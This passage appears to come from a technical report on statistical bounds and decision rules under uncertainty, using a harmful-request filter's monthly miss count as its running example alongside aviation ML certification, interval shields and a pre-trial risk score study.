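Peper and colleagues also check whether the ranges still hold in a new environment. They collect readings there and calculate the probability that each tile's new error rates are inside the old ranges. The median over all tiles was 65% to 78% in four unchanged environments and 0% in ten where a constant bias had cut the success rate to 51% or less. They left out smaller biases because they could not be sure which group those belonged in, so the test covered only the easy cases. The median can also be high when the ranges fail in almost half the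 tiles, and the vehicle may spend most of its time in those tiles.

Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, use the ranges while the system is running, in a *shield* that blocks actions it can't show to be safe enough. The shield doesn't know the true state, so it tracks a range of probabilities for each one. In their small example, the probability of state 1 is between 0.4 and 0.6, and the camera then gives a reading that has a probability of 0.7 to 0.9 in state 1 and 0.2 to 0.4 in state 2. By Bayes' rule, the lowest new probability of state 1 is

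0.4 × 0.7 / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) = 0.54

and the highest is 0.87. If an action is safe only in state 1, a shield that requires a probability of 0.5 allows it, and one that requires 0.6 blocks it.

On TaxiNet data, with each shield at its safest setting, 25.5% of 20-step runs failed with this shield, compared with 35.5% for a shield that treats the measured error rates as exact. But this shield blocked every action in 21.5% of runs, leaving them stuck, compared with 15.5% for the other shield. On a task where 50 states produce only three readings, failures fell from 16% to 6%, but 80% of runs got stuck. The calculation was too slow for the two largest of the four tasks.

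The formal guarantee weakens quickly with time. If each action is safe with probability at least β, and a safe action always keeps the system within its safe states, the system stays safe for *H* steps with probability at least β*ᴴ*. With β = 0.95, the highest value tested, this lower bound is only 36% over 20 steps. Raising it to 95% would require a β of about 0.997, and a shield that strict would probably block far more actions.

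## Judging whether a bound is narrow enough, and narrowing it

In the running example, the people responsible accept at most 250 misses a month, and the limits on prevalence and miss rate allow 20 to 400. Comparing a bound with a requirement has three possible results:

- **Every value meets the requirement.** The system passes, and the distance from the worst end to the requirement is the safety margin. A bound of 20 to 200 misses would leave a safety margin of 50.
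- **No value meets it.** The system is unacceptable. If at least 0.4% of requests were harmful and the filter missed at least 7% of them, there would be at least 280 misses.
- **The bound straddles the requirement.** The limits have not settled the matter. This is the filter's position.

A bound is narrow enough if it falls entirely on one side of the requirement. If the limit is 250, a bound of 20 to 240 is enough to show that the filter passes, despite its width. A bound of 245 to 255 is much narrower but leaves the result undecided because it includes values on both sides of the limit. A bound of 20 to 400 also leaves it undecided. The limit is 61% of the way from 20 to 400, but that doesn't give the filter a 61% chance of passing, because the error distribution is unknown.

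Several earlier bounds include values on both sides of an obvious requirement. For example, we can't tell from GPT-4's votes whether most of the texts were toxic, from the published recall figures whether a code-repair pipeline fixes at least a quarter of vulnerabilities, or from a correlation of 0.9 whether the best of 64 answers beats an ordinary one.

### Breakdown values

The *breakdown value* of an input is the worst value at which the system still meets the requirement when every other input is at its own worst limit. With 5,000 harmful requests, the filter can miss at most 250/5,000 = 5% of them. With a miss rate of 8%, at most 250/0.08 = 3,125 requests can be harmful, a prevalence of 0.3125%.

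The operator therefore doesn't need to know either rate precisely. Evidence that the miss rate is at most 5%, or that prevalence is at most 0.31%, is enough. Lowering both limits by less can also work, since a prevalence of 0.4% and a miss rate of 6.25% give exactly 250 misses. Showing that the filter fails is harder, because measuring only one of the rates can't establish it. Even if prevalence is known to be 0.5%, the miss rate could be 2%, which gives only 100 misses.

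Breakdown values are also useful for a system that passes. If the operator lowered the limit on prevalence to 0.25%, the worst case would be 200 misses, and the breakdown value for the miss rate would rise to 10%. The filter would then still meet the requirement if its miss rate turned out to be 9% instead of 8%.

Limits from a sample apply to long-run rates, so an operator who uses them needs a margin for random variation. If misses are independent and the expected number is 225 a month, about 95% of months will have 250 or fewer. With that margin, the breakdown values fall to 4.5% for the miss rate and 0.28% for prevalence.

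### Which input to measure first

To see which input contributes most to the width, the operator can fix each one in turn and recalculate.

| What the operator knows exactly | Misses per month |
|---|---|
| Neither rate | 20 to 400 |
| Prevalence is 0.2% | 40 to 160 |
| Miss rate is 4% | 40 to 200 |
| Prevalence is 0.4% | 80 to 320 |
| Miss rate is 6% | 60 to 300 |

Fixing prevalence at 0.2% narrows the bound slightly more than fixing the miss rate at 4%, though either would settle the matter. The last two rows show that the result depends on the value the operator finds. Comparing ratios avoids this problem. The highest possible prevalence is five times the lowest, and the highest miss rate is four times the lowest, so the worst outcome is 20 times the best. Learning the prevalence always reduces that factor to 4, while learning the miss rate reduces it to 5.

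This is only a slight advantage for prevalence, but the miss rate takes far more labels to bound, because every labelled request is evidence about prevalence while only harmful requests are evidence about the miss rate. The table assumes a true prevalence of 0.2% and a true miss rate of 4%, and shows how many labels the operator needs for an exact 95% upper limit that meets the requirement. It also includes a random audit of the requests that the filter let through, which counts misses directly.

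| What the operator measures | Labels for roughly an even chance of success | Labels for about an 80% chance | Other limit needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence, from random requests | 7,000 | 12,700 | Miss rate at most 8% |
| Misses, from random passed requests | 19,000 | 37,000 | None |
| Miss rate, from harmful requests | 675,000 to find 1,350 harmful ones | 1.35 million to find 2,700 | Prevalence at most 0.5% |

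Measuring the miss rate takes almost 100 times as many labels as measuring prevalence. At a prevalence of 0.5%, the operator would need to label 270,000 random requests to find 1,350 harmful ones, and at 0.1% they would need to label 1.35 million. User reports and attacks by testers supply harmful requests with less labeling, but these requests may be easier or harder to catch than ordinary harmful traffic. The direct audit takes about three times as many labels as measuring prevalence, but it is still attractive because it doesn't depend on the 8% limit.

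The usual normal approximation gives smaller samples, about 4,300 for prevalence and 1,040 for the miss rate, but these are too small. A sample of 4,300 would contain about nine harmful requests, and a count of nine gives an exact upper limit of 0.37%, above the breakdown value. The approximation is inaccurate here because the counts are so low.

Even the exact figures assume favourable conditions. If the 8% limit has a 2.5% chance of being wrong, as the earlier sample of 230 harmful requests suggests, the operator can allow only a 2.5% chance that the prevalence limit is wrong to keep the total at 5%. That raises the sample from 7,000 to about 9,000. If the operator instead allows a 5% chance that the prevalence limit is wrong but accounts for random variation in the monthly count, with an 8% miss rate, the sample rises from 7,000 to about 12,000.

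Labelling mistakes matter more when the cases being counted are rare. In a sample of 7,000 with 14 harmful requests, labellers who wrongly mark one harmless request in 1,000 would report about 21. The upper limit would then be 0.43%, and more evidence about the filter would seem necessary. An expert can correct this with little work by checking the 21. Finding harmful requests that the labellers overlooked is harder, because they could be anywhere among the other 6,979.

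The sample needed also grows steeply as the true rate approaches its breakdown value. If the true miss rate is 4.5% instead of 4%, the operator needs more than 5,000 harmful requests instead of 1,350. If it is 5.5%, more labels will only confirm that the rate is above 5%, and the operator needs better evidence about prevalence instead. A small first sample is therefore worthwhile, because it shows roughly how far each rate is from its breakdown value before the operator collects a large one.

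### Four causes of a wide bound

More labels don't always help, because a bound can be too wide for four different reasons.

| Cause | How the analyst can recognise it | Cure |
|---|---|---|
| Loose arithmetic | No permitted combination of inputs reaches the worst end | Rewrite the formula, split the inputs into smaller boxes, or search for the true extremes |
| Unknown dependence | The bound passes if errors are independent but not otherwise | Test the components together on the same cases |
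| Weak evidence on an input | Fixing that input at its best estimate makes the bound pass | Label more cases from the same population |
| No data where the system now operates | The bound would straddle the requirement even with unlimited old data | Label cases from the new conditions, or keep the system out of them |

Loose arithmetic is the easiest cause of a wide bound to fix, so it makes sense to check for it first. The filter's bound of 20 to 400 misses is sharp, so better arithmetic can't narrow it. The arithmetic was loose for the share of flagged requests that are harmful, where the calculated upper end of 0.451 was impossible.

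When a system has several checks, a bound can be wide mainly because the dependence between their errors is unknown. The earlier pair of filters miss at most 8% and 15% of harmful requests. If their misses were independent, both would miss at most 60 of 5,000 harmful requests, but without that assumption the limit is 400. Larger separate tests could lower that limit, but they wouldn't show how often the filters miss the same requests. The earlier joint test found three shared misses in 300 harmful requests, which gives a limit of 2.6%, or 130 misses. This shows that the pair meets the requirement using 300 harmful requests, while showing that the first filter meets it alone would take 1,350.

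Missing data about new conditions is easy to mistake for weak evidence, because both look like a shortage of labels. Suppose at most 3,000 requests a month are harmful, and a tenth of them are now in a language that was absent from the validation sample. The operator has to assume that the filter misses all 300 of those. That alone exceeds 250, so more labels in the old languages can't bring the bound down to 250. But if the filter misses at most five out of 100 labelled harmful requests in the new language, the upper limit on its miss rate there is at most 10.2%. The total is then at most 247 misses, with 31 in the new language and 216 in the old ones.

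A bound can be too wide for more than one reason. After fixing each one, the analyst should check the bound against the requirement again and stop once it passes, because narrowing it further only increases the safety margin.

### Bounds that were too loose for aircraft

Aviation provides an example of bounds that were valid but of little use. In the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning, published in 2024, the European Union's aviation safety regulator, EASA, set an objective that companies seeking approval for a learned component should provide "quantifiable generalisation bounds". A generalisation bound is an upper limit, at a stated level of confidence, on the gap between a model's error on its training data and its error in use.

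Statistical theory supplies such bounds without any test data. The concept paper gives one based on the *VC dimension*, the largest number of cases that a family of models could sort into two classes in every possible way. If *d* is the VC dimension, *n* is the number of training cases and *δ* is the accepted chance of being wrong, then

gap < √((*d* × log(2*n*/*d*) + log(1/*δ*)) / *n*)

Suppose a family of neural networks has a VC dimension of one million. With ten million training images, the formula bounds the gap between training error and error on new images at 55 percentage points, so a network that makes no errors in training could still be wrong on more than half of new images. Lowering this bound to 5 points would take more than 3.5 billion images. The bound is loose because it must hold for every network that training could have produced, including ones that memorise the images.

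The concept paper draws the same conclusion from *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks*, a 2020 report by EASA and Daedalean, a company that develops automatic flight systems. It says the bounds for large models such as neural networks are often too large unless the developer has an unreasonable amount of training data. EASA allows that sharper theoretical bounds may become usable. Until then, it suggests using bounds from a large separate test set, which don't depend on the model's complexity.

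This bound is much narrower. By Hoeffding's inequality, 10,000 independent test images limit the gap between the error in the test and the error in use to 1.2 percentage points. The size of the network doesn't matter, because the bound only has to hold for the one network that the developer finished and tested. The bound fails if developers use the test images to choose between networks, and according to the concept paper, later changing the data or the training may require a new test set. It also doesn't apply to systems that continue learning in use.

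The size of a test set limits how low an error rate it can establish. If 10,000 images produce no errors, the upper limit on the error rate is 0.03%. Lowering that limit to one in ten million would take about 30 million images without an error. These figures also assume that the images are independent, but a camera records many similar images during a single landing.

Developers can combine several bounds with other safeguards, as in Daedalean's landing system, one of the examples in the concept paper. The system finds the runway in a camera image and shows a pilot how far the aircraft is from the correct approach path. The test data include runways that the network never saw in training. Separate groups prepared the training and test data, and nobody labelled the test images until the test phase. The developers combine a bound from test results with theoretical ones, and ordinary software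 smooths the position estimates over time so that the chance of error doesn't build up. The system also switches off its guidance when an image looks unlike the training data or its estimated uncertainty is high.

Switching the network off in conditions that nobody tested is a remedy for missing data. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024) write in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* that guaranteeing performance on unseen data requires checking that the inputs fit the expected distribution. They also require that the guarantee still hold when the network moves from the computers that trained it to the hardware on the aircraft. Compressing a network to fit that hardware produces a new network, so the company has to show that the old test results still apply.

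A regulator can restrict a type of learning partly because bounds for it are hard to produce. EASA initially limits unsupervised learning, in which a model learns from unlabelled data, to components with low safety requirements, partly because it expects generalisation bounds to be harder to provide for this type of learning.

Theoretical bounds can also mislead people who use them to compare models. The MLEAP Consortium's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), a research project for the regulator, lists misunderstanding of these bounds among the pitfalls it found in practice. For some measures based on the size of a network's weights, networks with better scores tend to perform worse on new data, so a developer who picks a network by such a score could end up with a less accurate system.

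### Whether worst-case bounds are too pessimistic

People who have to pay for extra labels or give up a useful system often complain that a worst-case bound is too pessimistic. The filter reaches 400 misses only if prevalence and miss rate are both at their upper limits in the same month. Some guarantees in earlier sections were also much worse than the systems' actual performance. For example, a simulated vehicle with a guaranteed success rate of 69% succeeded in every ordinary test run.

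The usual objection to narrowing a bound without new evidence is that the narrower figure depends on the assumptions added. If the operator assumes that prevalence and miss rate are independent and uniform between their limits, the chance of more than 250 misses is 14%. If the operator instead assumes that both are uniform on a logarithmic scale, it is 5%. A manager who accepts a 10% risk would reject the filter on the first calculation and approve it on the second, even though the evidence is the same.

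Iskandar argues that analysts in health economics choose standard distributions mainly for convenience, and his reanalysis of a knee surgery study shows what this can hide. The original study had no data for six of the probabilities in its model, such as the chance of going from a minor complication to a serious one, so it used values from similar changes in a patient's condition. It also reported no variances, so for the version with standard distributions Iskandar assumed a standard deviation of 20% of each mean.

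The net benefit had to be positive, with each year of good health valued at £30,000. It was positive with ordinary distributions, but the p-boxes included both positive and negative values. The confident result therefore depended partly on the distributions' shapes and the 20% figure, which didn't come from data on this operation.

But the p-boxes don't avoid the problem completely. Iskandar's most alarming result, the possible loss of at least £600,000, depended on his choice to widen the ranges tenfold. It shows that the conclusion is sensitive to the ranges, but it shouldn't be read as a realistic forecast. An analyst can make any bound extend to both sides of the requirement by widening the input limits enough, so pessimistic limits need evidence as much as optimistic distributions do.

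A bound is easiest to criticize as too pessimistic when it leaves out something the analyst knows. Suppose the operator finds 14 harmful requests in a random sample of 7,000, in addition to the 10 misses in the separate sample of 230 harmful requests. Multiplying the upper limits on the two rates, 0.3125% for harmful requests and 8% for misses, gives 250 misses per million requests. But the two samples are independent, so both are unlikely to be misleadingly low at once. An approximate calculation that uses this independence gives a 95% upper limit of roughly 180 per million. The operator can justify the lower figure by showing that it drew the samples separately, though the figure still applies only to the traffic the samples came from.

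Prevalence and miss rate can rise together from month to month even when the samples are independent. This worst case is quite plausible, since an organised attack could raise both at once. Pessimism is a bigger problem in a calculation with 100 unrelated inputs, because the worst case requires all 100 to be wrong at the same time.

When people disagree about whether a bound is too pessimistic, it helps to work out which assumption would let the filter pass. For example, the filter passes if its miss rate never exceeds 5% in months with more than 3,125 harmful requests, even if it misses 8% in quieter months. That assumption is much weaker than independence, and the operator can look for evidence against it by auditing the busiest months.

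## Choosing what to do when the bound does not settle the matter

The requirement falls within the bound of 20 to 400 misses, and better evidence takes time to collect. Meanwhile, the operator has to decide how to handle next month's requests. Suppose there are three options, and the operator measures losses in units of one missed harmful request. Running the filter alone gives a loss of *x*, the number of requests it misses. Adding human review gives a loss of 60 + 0.25*x*, because the reviewers' work counts as 60 and they let a quarter of the misses through. Withholding the service for the month gives a loss of 150 in value to its users.

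### Three rules that disagree

| Option | Cost if *x* = 20 | Cost if *x* = 400 | Worst regret | Equal mix of best and worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter alone | 20 | 400 | 250 | 210 |
| Filter and review | 65 | 160 | 45 | 112.5 |
| Withhold | 150 | 150 | 130 | 150 |

**Best worst case.** The statistician Abraham Wald proposed choosing the option whose worst result is least bad. The worst costs are 400, 160 and 150, so the operator withholds the service. Sniedovich (2007), in *The Art and Science of Modeling Decision-Making Under Severe Uncertainty*, describes this rule as assuming that nature always plays against the decision maker. In his example, one sealed envelope contains 201 or 202 dollars, and another contains one of six amounts, from 2 dollars to 500 million. A decision maker following Wald's rule picks the first, although five of the six amounts in the second are above 50,000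 dollars.

The choice also depends heavily on the upper limit, which is often the hardest number to establish. If the operator could lower it from 400 to 350, review would cost at most 147.5, and the rule would select review instead of withholding.

The operator can choose the option with the **smallest worst regret**, where regret is an option's cost minus the cost of whichever option turns out to be cheapest. The filter alone is cheapest if *x* is below 80, review is cheapest from 80 to 360, and withholding is cheapest above 360. Review has its largest regret at *x* = 20, where it costs 45 more than the filter alone. The other two options can have much larger regrets, so the operator chooses review. This rule comes from Leonard Savage. Sniedovich (2008), in *Anatomy of a Misguided Maximin/Minimax Formulation of Info-Gap's Robustness Model*, calls it a variant of Wald's rule because it minimizes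 worst-case regret instead of worst-case cost.

A weakness of the regret rule is that adding an option it rejects can change which of the other options it selects. Suppose an insurer offers, for a price of 420, to pay the operator 2 for every miss by the filter alone. The total cost of that option is 420 − *x*, which is 400 when *x* is 20 and 20 when *x* is 400. Its worst regret is 380, so the rule rejects it. But its low cost when *x* is 400 raises the worst regret of review to 140. The worst regret of withholding stays at 130, so the operator now withholds the service.

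The economist Leonid Hurwicz suggested scoring each option by a weighted average of its worst and best costs, with weight *w* on the worst and 1 − *w* on the best. The filter alone scores 20 + 380*w*, review scores 65 + 95*w* and withholding scores 150. The operator picks the lowest score, which means running the filter alone if *w* is below 0.16, adding review if it is between 0.16 and 0.89, and withholding the service if it is higher. The evidence does not determine *w*, but most weights lead to review here. A weight of one half gives the same scores as assuming that *x* is uniform between its limits, because each cost is linear in *x*.

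If the limit of 250 misses is strict, it rules out using the filter alone but allows review, because at most 100 misses get past the reviewers. The first two rules still disagree about the remaining options. Withholding's worst-case cost is 10 lower than review's, but withholding costs 85 more if *x* is 20. An operator who could not survive a cost above 150 has a good reason to withhold. For most others, accepting up to 85 in extra cost to avoid a possible extra 10 seems a poor trade.

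The figure of 0.25 is also uncertain in practice. Among the original three options, review still has the smallest maximum regret unless reviewers let through more than 55% of the misses. Withholding has the best worst-case outcome however poor the reviewers are.

### Options that share an unknown

The filter alone costs between 20 and 400, and review costs between 65 and 160. These ranges overlap, so comparing them can't show which option is cheaper. But both costs depend on the same *x*, and the difference is

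cost of filter alone − cost of review = 0.75*x* − 60

Review is therefore cheaper whenever *x* exceeds 80. The operator can choose between the two options by finding out whether *x* is above or below 80, without estimating it precisely.

Suppose an audit raises the lower limit from 20 to 100. The filter alone then costs 100 to 400, and review costs 85 to 160. These ranges overlap, but review costs at least 15 less for every possible *x*. Comparing the highest cost of review with the lowest cost of the filter alone would be a mistake, because it assumes 400 misses for one and 100 for the other, when *x* is the same for both. The same mistake occurs in interval arithmetic when a quantity appears twice in a formula and each appearance is allowed to vary separately.

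### Info-gap analysis

The rules above need limits on *x*, except that an operator with no upper limit could still rule out the filter alone under Wald's rule. Info-gap analysis, which the engineer Yakov Ben-Haim developed, starts from a best guess instead and asks how wrong it can be before the requirement fails. With best guesses of 0.2% for prevalence and 4% for the miss rate, the operator expects 80 misses. The method surrounds this guess with a family of growing ranges, such as all values from 80/*h* to 80*h*, and then finds

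robustness = the largest *h* for which every value in the range meets the requirement

The filter alone meets the requirement up to 250 misses, so its robustness is 250/80, or about 3. With review, the filter could miss 1,000 requests before more than 250 got through, so the robustness is 1,000/80, or 12.5. Ben-Haim argues in *Doing Our Best* (2012) that under uncertainty people should maximise this kind of robustness rather than performance.

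Robustness depends on how the analyst measures error. If prevalence and the miss rate can each be wrong by a factor of *h*, their product can be wrong by *h*², and the robustness of the filter alone falls to 1.8. An analyst comparing two options has to use the same family of ranges for both.

Info-gap analysis and Wald's rule can lead to different decisions. Suppose the operator can't spend more than 120. Withholding costs 150, so it is certain to exceed the budget. The filter alone stays within the budget up to 120 misses, and review does so up to 240, or three times the best guess. Wald's rule still leads to withholding, while info-gap analysis leads to review. Ben-Haim (2010), in *Frequently Asked Questions about info-gap decision theory*, makes the general argument that if no option can guarantee an acceptable result, it makes sense to choose the one that gives an acceptable result over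 the widest range.

Sniedovich's main objection is that info-gap analysis tests only values near the guess. The filter's robustness is about 3 whether the true count could reach 300 or 5,000, because the calculation stops at the first failure. He argues that when uncertainty is severe, the guess is likely to be poor, so there is no reason to test only the values around it.

In his example, an investor divides money between two assets and needs a return of at least 10. If the investor's best guess is that the assets will return 16 and 14, the most robust choice is to put 60% in the first. This share depends almost entirely on the guess, which the investor doesn't trust. It rises from 0% to 100% as the guess moves from 10 and 20 to 20 and 10.

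Ben-Haim replies that the analysis isn't local, because the family of ranges usually grows without limit and has no known worst case. He also says it doesn't assume the guess is correct, since its purpose is to find out how wrong the guess can be. How much robustness is enough remains a value judgement. Sniedovich responds in *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (2011) that the values beyond the first failure are a "No Man's Land" and don't affect the result, however far the family extends.

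Sniedovich's objection is mathematically correct, but it matters more for some problems than for others. For the filter, more misses are always worse, so once the requirement fails at 250, it also fails at every higher number. The analysis has therefore found every acceptable value, and the robustness of 3 is the breakdown value divided by the best guess. With several unknowns, however, an option might fail only in a small region near the best guess. Info-gap analysis would rank it below an option that works near the guess but fails almost everywhere else.

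The same distinction helps clarify Ben-Haim's claim that greater robustness sometimes means a greater probability of success. With a budget of 120, review succeeds whenever the filter alone does, and also when *x* is between 120 and 240, so it is at least as likely to succeed under any distribution. This argument doesn't work if each option succeeds in some cases where the other fails.

They also disagree about whether info-gap analysis is new. Sniedovich proves that it is a special case of Wald's rule in which the payoff is *h* if every value in the range meets the requirement, and zero otherwise. Ben-Haim accepts that Wald's rule can describe the resulting choices, but says a person who applies the rule directly to costs may choose differently. The budget example shows that both claims are correct.

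A robustness of 3 isn't enough to show that the filter is safe, because the limits allow 400 misses, five times the best guess. If the operator had no limits, they could use a record of past guesses instead. A threefold allowance would be reassuring if those guesses had rarely been wrong by more than a factor of two.

### Improving on a current policy

Often there is already a policy in use, and people want to change it only if the change can't make things worse. Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, study this problem for an agent that acts repeatedly. They estimate how each action changes the situation and put a limit on the error in each estimate. These limits define a set of possible models of the environment. They then look for the policy that maximises

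the smallest value, over all models in the set, of (return of new policy − return of baseline)

Keeping the baseline gives a difference of zero in every model, so the best achievable value is never negative. If the true model is in the set, the chosen policy does at least as well as the baseline. Max-min training of a policy on a proxy reward uses a similar comparison with a reference policy.

The common alternative is to accept a new policy only if its worst return is higher than the baseline's best. Petrik and colleagues give an example where this test fails badly. Two policies take the same action in a situation whose result could be anywhere from very bad to very good, but the new policy does better by 1 elsewhere. The test rejects the new policy because its worst return is −9 and the baseline's best is +10, even though the new policy is always better by 1 when both are evaluated under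 the same model. The test would also reject the baseline if it were compared with itself.

They also find that the best policy may have to choose at random. For example, one action might gain 1 in the first of two possible models and nothing in the second, while another does the reverse. Neither action guarantees a gain, but choosing each at random half the time guarantees an average gain of 0.5. The filter's operator could similarly review 88% of requests and run the filter alone on a random 12%. If the costs scale with traffic, this lowers the worst regret from 45 to about 39.

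Finding the best policy exactly is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every large problem. Petrik and colleagues propose an approximation that treats the effects of the baseline's own actions as known. This is reasonable if the baseline generated most of the data, but it narrows the set of models considered, which may then exclude the true one, so the guarantee no longer strictly holds. In simulations of a website's customers and of a battery that trades electricity, the approximation usually improved on the baseline more than the other methods did. It kept the baseline's action where the model was poor and changed it where the model was good. Optimising the estimated model without allowing for error sometimes gave a policy much worse than the baseline.

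### A pre-trial risk score

*Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2021) applies this idea to a risk assessment that judges in Dane County, Wisconsin, see when deciding how to release people awaiting trial. One part of the assessment adds up points for factors such as a current violent offence, a pending charge and past convictions. It flags anyone with at least 4 points as at higher risk of a new violent offence.

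The data come from an experiment with 1,891 first-arrest cases. A judge saw the assessment in 948 of them, chosen at random. A new violent offence followed in 109 of the 1,891 cases. Everyone with 4 points got a flag and no one with 3 points did, so the data can't directly show what a different threshold would do.

Ben-Michael and colleagues bound the missing effects by assuming that they change only gradually with the number of points. They set the largest change allowed per point at three times the largest difference between neighbouring estimates. This gives 4.7 percentage points for assessments without a flag, which is a useful limit, but 130 for assessments with a flag, which allows almost anything. They can therefore draw some conclusions about removing flags but almost none about adding them.

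The safe rule depends on how bad a violent offence is compared with an unnecessary flag.

| What Ben-Michael and colleagues change | Safe rule at 80% confidence |
|---|---|
| The threshold, if an offence costs 1 to 11 times as much as a flag | Flag only at 6 points, which removes 95% of flags |
| The threshold, if an offence costs at least 11 times as much | Keep the threshold at 4 |
| The points for each risk factor, if an offence costs at least 5 times as much | Keep the current points |
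| The points, counting the cost of judges' bail decisions instead of flags | Keep the current points |

They also looked for a better version of the table that recommends cash bail or release on a signed promise. They found no safe change unless a violent offence counted as no worse than a recommendation of cash bail.

The switch at 11 means that removing the flags could, in the worst case, raise the rate of violent offences by about 1/11, or 9 percentage points, among the people who lose them. Many people would consider a violent offence more than 11 times as bad as a flag, and for them the study does not support changing the threshold. The fourth row of the table is probably more relevant than the first, because a flag does most of its harm through the judge's decision, and the assessment had only small and uncertain effects on those decisions.

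The word "safe" also overstates the guarantee. At 80% confidence, the bounds may fail up to one time in five. The theorem for a limited sample adds an allowance for sampling error. With 1,891 cases and a further 10% chance of failure, this allowance is at least 0.49 times the largest value on the cost scale, or 4.9 flags per case if one offence counts as 10 flags. Only 16% of cases had a flag, so removing every flag would lower the cost by at most 0.16 flags per case. Because the allowance is so much larger than this possible gain, the support for the new threshold comes almost entirely from the estimated bounds.

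### What caution can cost

A safe policy may be much worse than the best one. Ben-Michael and colleagues prove a limit on this loss when the value of avoiding a bad outcome is the same for every action:

loss against the best policy ≤ value of avoiding one bad outcome × average width of the bounds

The width is the gap between the upper and lower limits on the probability of a good outcome, for whichever action has the wider gap in each case. The proof has three steps. First, the safe policy does at least as well as its worst case. Second, that worst case is at least as good as the best policy's worst case, since otherwise the method would have picked the best policy. Third, the best policy's true result exceeds its worst case by at most the width times the value of a good outcome.

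Narrower bounds therefore reduce both the risk and the performance lost to caution. In a small simulated example, the safe policy improved the average result by 2.5%, compared with 4.2% for the best policy. But the limit on the possible loss can be loose. If the bounds are 10 percentage points wide and an offence counts as much as 10 flags, the possible loss is equivalent to 1 flag per case, the same as flagging everybody. When the researchers allowed risk factors to interact, the bounds were more than 75% of their maximum width even without sampling error.

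### When staying with the baseline is unsafe

A policy can be safe in this sense and still be dangerous, because the guarantee only compares it with the baseline. Suppose the filter's operator allows a change only if it can't increase the loss. The same evidence would then justify keeping whichever option is already in place. If the filter runs alone, it stays that way, because adding review might increase the loss by 45 and withholding the service might increase it by 130. If review is already in place, it stays, because dropping it might increase the loss by 240 and withholding the service might increase it by 85. If the service is withheld, it stays withheld, because starting it with review might increase the loss by 10.

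The operator therefore also has to compare the baseline with the requirement. Keeping the familiar filter is not automatically cautious, because the filter alone could miss 400 requests.

A baseline can also become unsafe when conditions change, for example when a new kind of attack appears. Both methods depend on the true situation being within their stated limits, and after such a change, the baseline's good record is no evidence that it still is.

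Ben-Michael and colleagues point out that their guarantee applies to average outcomes, so a change that passes could still harm a subgroup. The baseline may already be harming one. If the scale used to weigh harms leaves one out, such as the effect of detention on a person's family, a rule that causes too much of that harm will look safer than it is.

Keeping the baseline can also prevent anyone from learning about the alternatives. As long as every person with 4 points gets a flag, nobody can observe what happens to these people without one. If the people responsible consider it ethical, they can run a small randomised trial to find out.

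For the filter, the operator could run a trial by adding review to a random tenth of the traffic for one month. If the costs scale with traffic, the trial would cost at most 4.5 more than running the filter alone. The reviewers would catch about 1.5 harmful requests on average if *x* is 20, 6 if it is 80 and 30 if it is 400. If *x* is close to 80, one month may not show whether it is above or below 80, but the filter alone and review would then cost nearly the same.
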